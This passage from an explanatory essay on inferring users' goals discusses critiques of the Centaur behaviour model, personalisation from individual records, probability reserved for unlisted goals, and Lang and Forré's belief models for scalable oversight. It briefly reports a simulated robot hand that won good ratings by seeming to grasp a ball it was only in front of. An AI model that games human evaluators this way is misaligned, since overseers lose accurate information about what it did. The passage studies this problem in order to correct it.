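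In the earlier example, training on human choices improves the likelihood. If it raised the weight of each of the teacher's messages from 1.2:1 to 2:1, the teacher would need seven messages instead of 26. But the data would have to include people like the teacher. Centaur's data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries, according to Whalen, a reporter for The Debrief. Many experiments also set participants' goals, such as winning points, so the data contain little about which goals people bring to an assistant.

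A more worrying problem is that Centaur's predictions may depend too little on the person's goal. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four experiments on which Centaur had done best and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of each person's choices and results. Centaur still predicted the next choice better than the psychologists' models did. A model used as a likelihood should change its predictions when the goal changes, and one that mostly continues a pattern of past choices would do this poorly.

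Centaur also beat those models with false instructions to choose J every time. This is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because people in the records chose other options, and a good predictor would conclude that they weren't following the instructions. Centaur predicted significantly better with the real instructions in all four experiments, so it made some use of them.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur simulate a participant through a whole task instead of predicting a real person's next choice. In one task, one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap halfway through. People change their choice within several rounds, but some of Centaur's simulated participants never did. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a model built for that test was better than Centaur at both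 predicting and simulating people. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's simulations were human-like, including on a task where Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour differed substantially from people's.

This matters more for simulated users than for goal inference. In goal inference, the likelihood model only has to predict a real person's next action, and using that person's real history keeps its predictions from drifting.

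Two other critiques concern what kind of model Centaur is. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur completes stories about experiments rather than taking part in them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. A developer could accept both points and still use Centaur for likelihoods. But Christiano's problem would remain, because a model can predict people's mistakes accurately without identifying them as mistakes.

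### Using a person's own record

Centaur's training data did not link each person's records across experiments, so the model learned mostly how people in general behave. In *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues had 601 people each do several of 12 tasks, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's record in another.

To check whether the model was using the individual's record, researchers replaced it with a stranger's. On tasks about risk and delay, the model typically gave 45% probability to the person's actual choice when it had that person's record, 42% with a stranger's, and 41% with none. On tasks about categories and estimates, a person's own record was better than a stranger's by less than one percentage point.

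The gains mostly disappeared on tasks left out of training. The model beat the researchers' own version of Centaur on 9 of these 12 tasks, but across all 12, the probability it assigned to people's actual choices was less than 1% higher in relative terms.

People's opinions can replace demographic labels in the same way. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, used survey answers from 18,339 Americans to 1,476 questions. They gave each person i a list of 16 numbers, uᵢ, and each question j another, qⱼ, and chose the numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

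Σ (uᵢ · qⱼ − rᵢⱼ)², where rᵢⱼ is the person's answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and the sum runs over every answer given

People who answer alike get similar numbers, whatever their age or party. A small added network then turns a person's numbers into an input that steers the language model's answers. This method steered models 57% to 77% better than the best method it was compared with.

The researchers also sorted people into six clusters with similar numbers. Two of the clusters leaned Republican, so a party label would have merged them, but 73% of one called admitting more legal immigrants a lower priority, while 99% of the other called it a top priority.

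Six clusters are still far too few to represent someone like the teacher. If 1% of people hold a view, that is about 180 people in this survey. Clusters have about 3,000 members on average, so the view would be lost in a description of a cluster's average member. The individual numbers could preserve it, but only after the person has answered some questions.

A record of the user's past conversations, when there is one, can help a great deal. In the earlier example, if the record shows that the user is a teacher, the probability that they want the mistakes kept starts at 30%. One message with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 raises it to 56%. Even if each message has a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, the probability passes 50% after five such messages.

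### Reserving probability for goals not on the list

Doubt can stop a system from ruling out a goal before information about it arrives, though it adds no information itself. The simplest method is to reserve some probability for "something else", as GOOD does with its "Unspecified Goal". Suppose the system lists only clean text as a goal and reserves the remaining probability for "something else". The table shows how many messages the teacher would need before "something else" passes 50%. The last column assumes that 3 to 1 is correct and that 1% of users want their mistakes kept.

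| Share reserved | Messages needed at 3 to 1 | Messages needed at 1.2 to 1 | False alarms for each real case, at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 26 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 3 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 33 |

Reserving a large probability for unlisted goals makes the system flag them readily and usually wrongly. With 20% reserved, 11 of every 12 users it flags actually want clean text. At that error rate, the system could reasonably ask all 12 a question, but not put their spelling mistakes back.

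A reserve doesn't help if the model interprets messages as the opposite of what they mean or, as with GOOD's placeholder, doesn't represent the missing goal. Logs from real users could reveal such errors. If the model predicts a message once in 100,000 conversations but it appears once in 1,000, the model is wrong about either what people want or how they ask for it. A developer can learn this without interpreting the message.

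### Belief model covering

People's feedback can also mislead a system when they are wrong about what the AI did. In one early experiment, people watching a video gave good marks to a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the person believed the AI did in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). The system could then learn that people wanted the hand to grasp the ball, rather than just to be in front of it.

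In their theory, a rating depends on the features a person thinks are present:

rating = Σ b(f) r(f), where b(f) is how strongly the person believes feature f is present, r(f) is how much they like it, and the sum runs over every feature

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the system knows which features she sees in each.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
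|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only values that fit both stories 2 and 4 are 2 for non-linear plots and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness.

No designer knows a real person's beliefs this precisely, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if, for any tastes the second allows, the first can produce the same ratings and the same true judgments of everything the AI might do. The designer then needs only a model that covers the true one. Lang and Forré prove that if only one set of true judgments fits the ratings under such a model, that set is correct.

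However, a wider model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Suppose children who like scary stories always dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and Alice has rated only stories 1, 2 and 4. Her value for moral lessons is −1, so her value for scariness must be 1. A designer who isn't sure of that rule can drop it, which gives a wider model that still includes the narrower one. But then Alice's value for scariness could be anything, and she has to rate a scary story before the system can learn more.

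Ratings can't show how a person feels about something they never notice. A programmer who never notices security holes, for example, will rate code the same way whether they hate such holes or love them. Lang and Forré show that a single program in which the programmer does notice a hole can resolve the ambiguity, even if they miss holes in other programs, provided the system knows which ones they miss.

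Too much doubt could stop an assistant from learning about the teacher. Suppose people who want their mistakes kept complain after 60% of replies. The assistant is unsure how often people who want clean text complain, and considers 20% and 60% equally likely. The first complaint is then 1.5 to 1 evidence for keeping the mistakes. However many complaints follow, the combined evidence never exceeds 2 to 1, so the probability that the teacher wants the mistakes kept never rises above 2%. To learn more, the assistant needs a different kind of evidence, such as the answer to a direct question or figures on how often other users complain.

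Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large language model, whose internal representations would supply the features. To reproduce the person's blind spots, they would prompt it to think "like a typical human evaluator". This brings the circularity back, because the blind spots would then depend on the model's picture of a typical person, and an atypical person may notice other things. They call this part of their proposal speculative and have not tested it. They also describe a case that avoids the problem. When people miss something only because it is out of view, the developer can hide the same thing from the model.

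A wide model also needs many ratings. Alice's four features required four rated stories, so a representation with 4,000 independent directions would require at least 4,000 rated examples, unless other assumptions narrowed the possibilities.

### What the extra questions cost

In the running example, asking people whether they want to keep their mistakes doesn't help 99 in 100 of them. If a model has learned from human text what most people want, making it more doubtful mostly slows its help. Unmodified Llama's results suggest that it has learned a lot about most people.

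The evidence on this trade-off is thin. In the photograph study, people stopped after a median of three answers, even though the researchers paid them and offered a bonus for good results. Better questions saved them time, but both assistants asked a question at every turn, so the study could not show whether people would have preferred no questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared questioning with other ways of describing a preference, but their participants were there to describe their preferences, and may have been more patient with questions than someone who wants a paragraph made longer.

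Asking can also introduce errors, as when Qwen invented more goals after Sikes and Sreedharan told it to ask questions.

Assistants also stop asking questions too soon when they can choose when to stop. In the simulations by M R and colleagues, giving trained assistants this choice lowered the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as still rare in practice, despite several methods for training models to ask them.

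An assistant can sometimes get much of the benefit of asking a question by saying what it has done, such as correcting the spelling. Most users would need only a second or two to read the note, and the teacher could reply "put the mistakes back", which the assistant is unlikely to mistake for a remark about tone. This works only when the action is easy to undo and the assistant knows which of its assumptions are worth mentioning.
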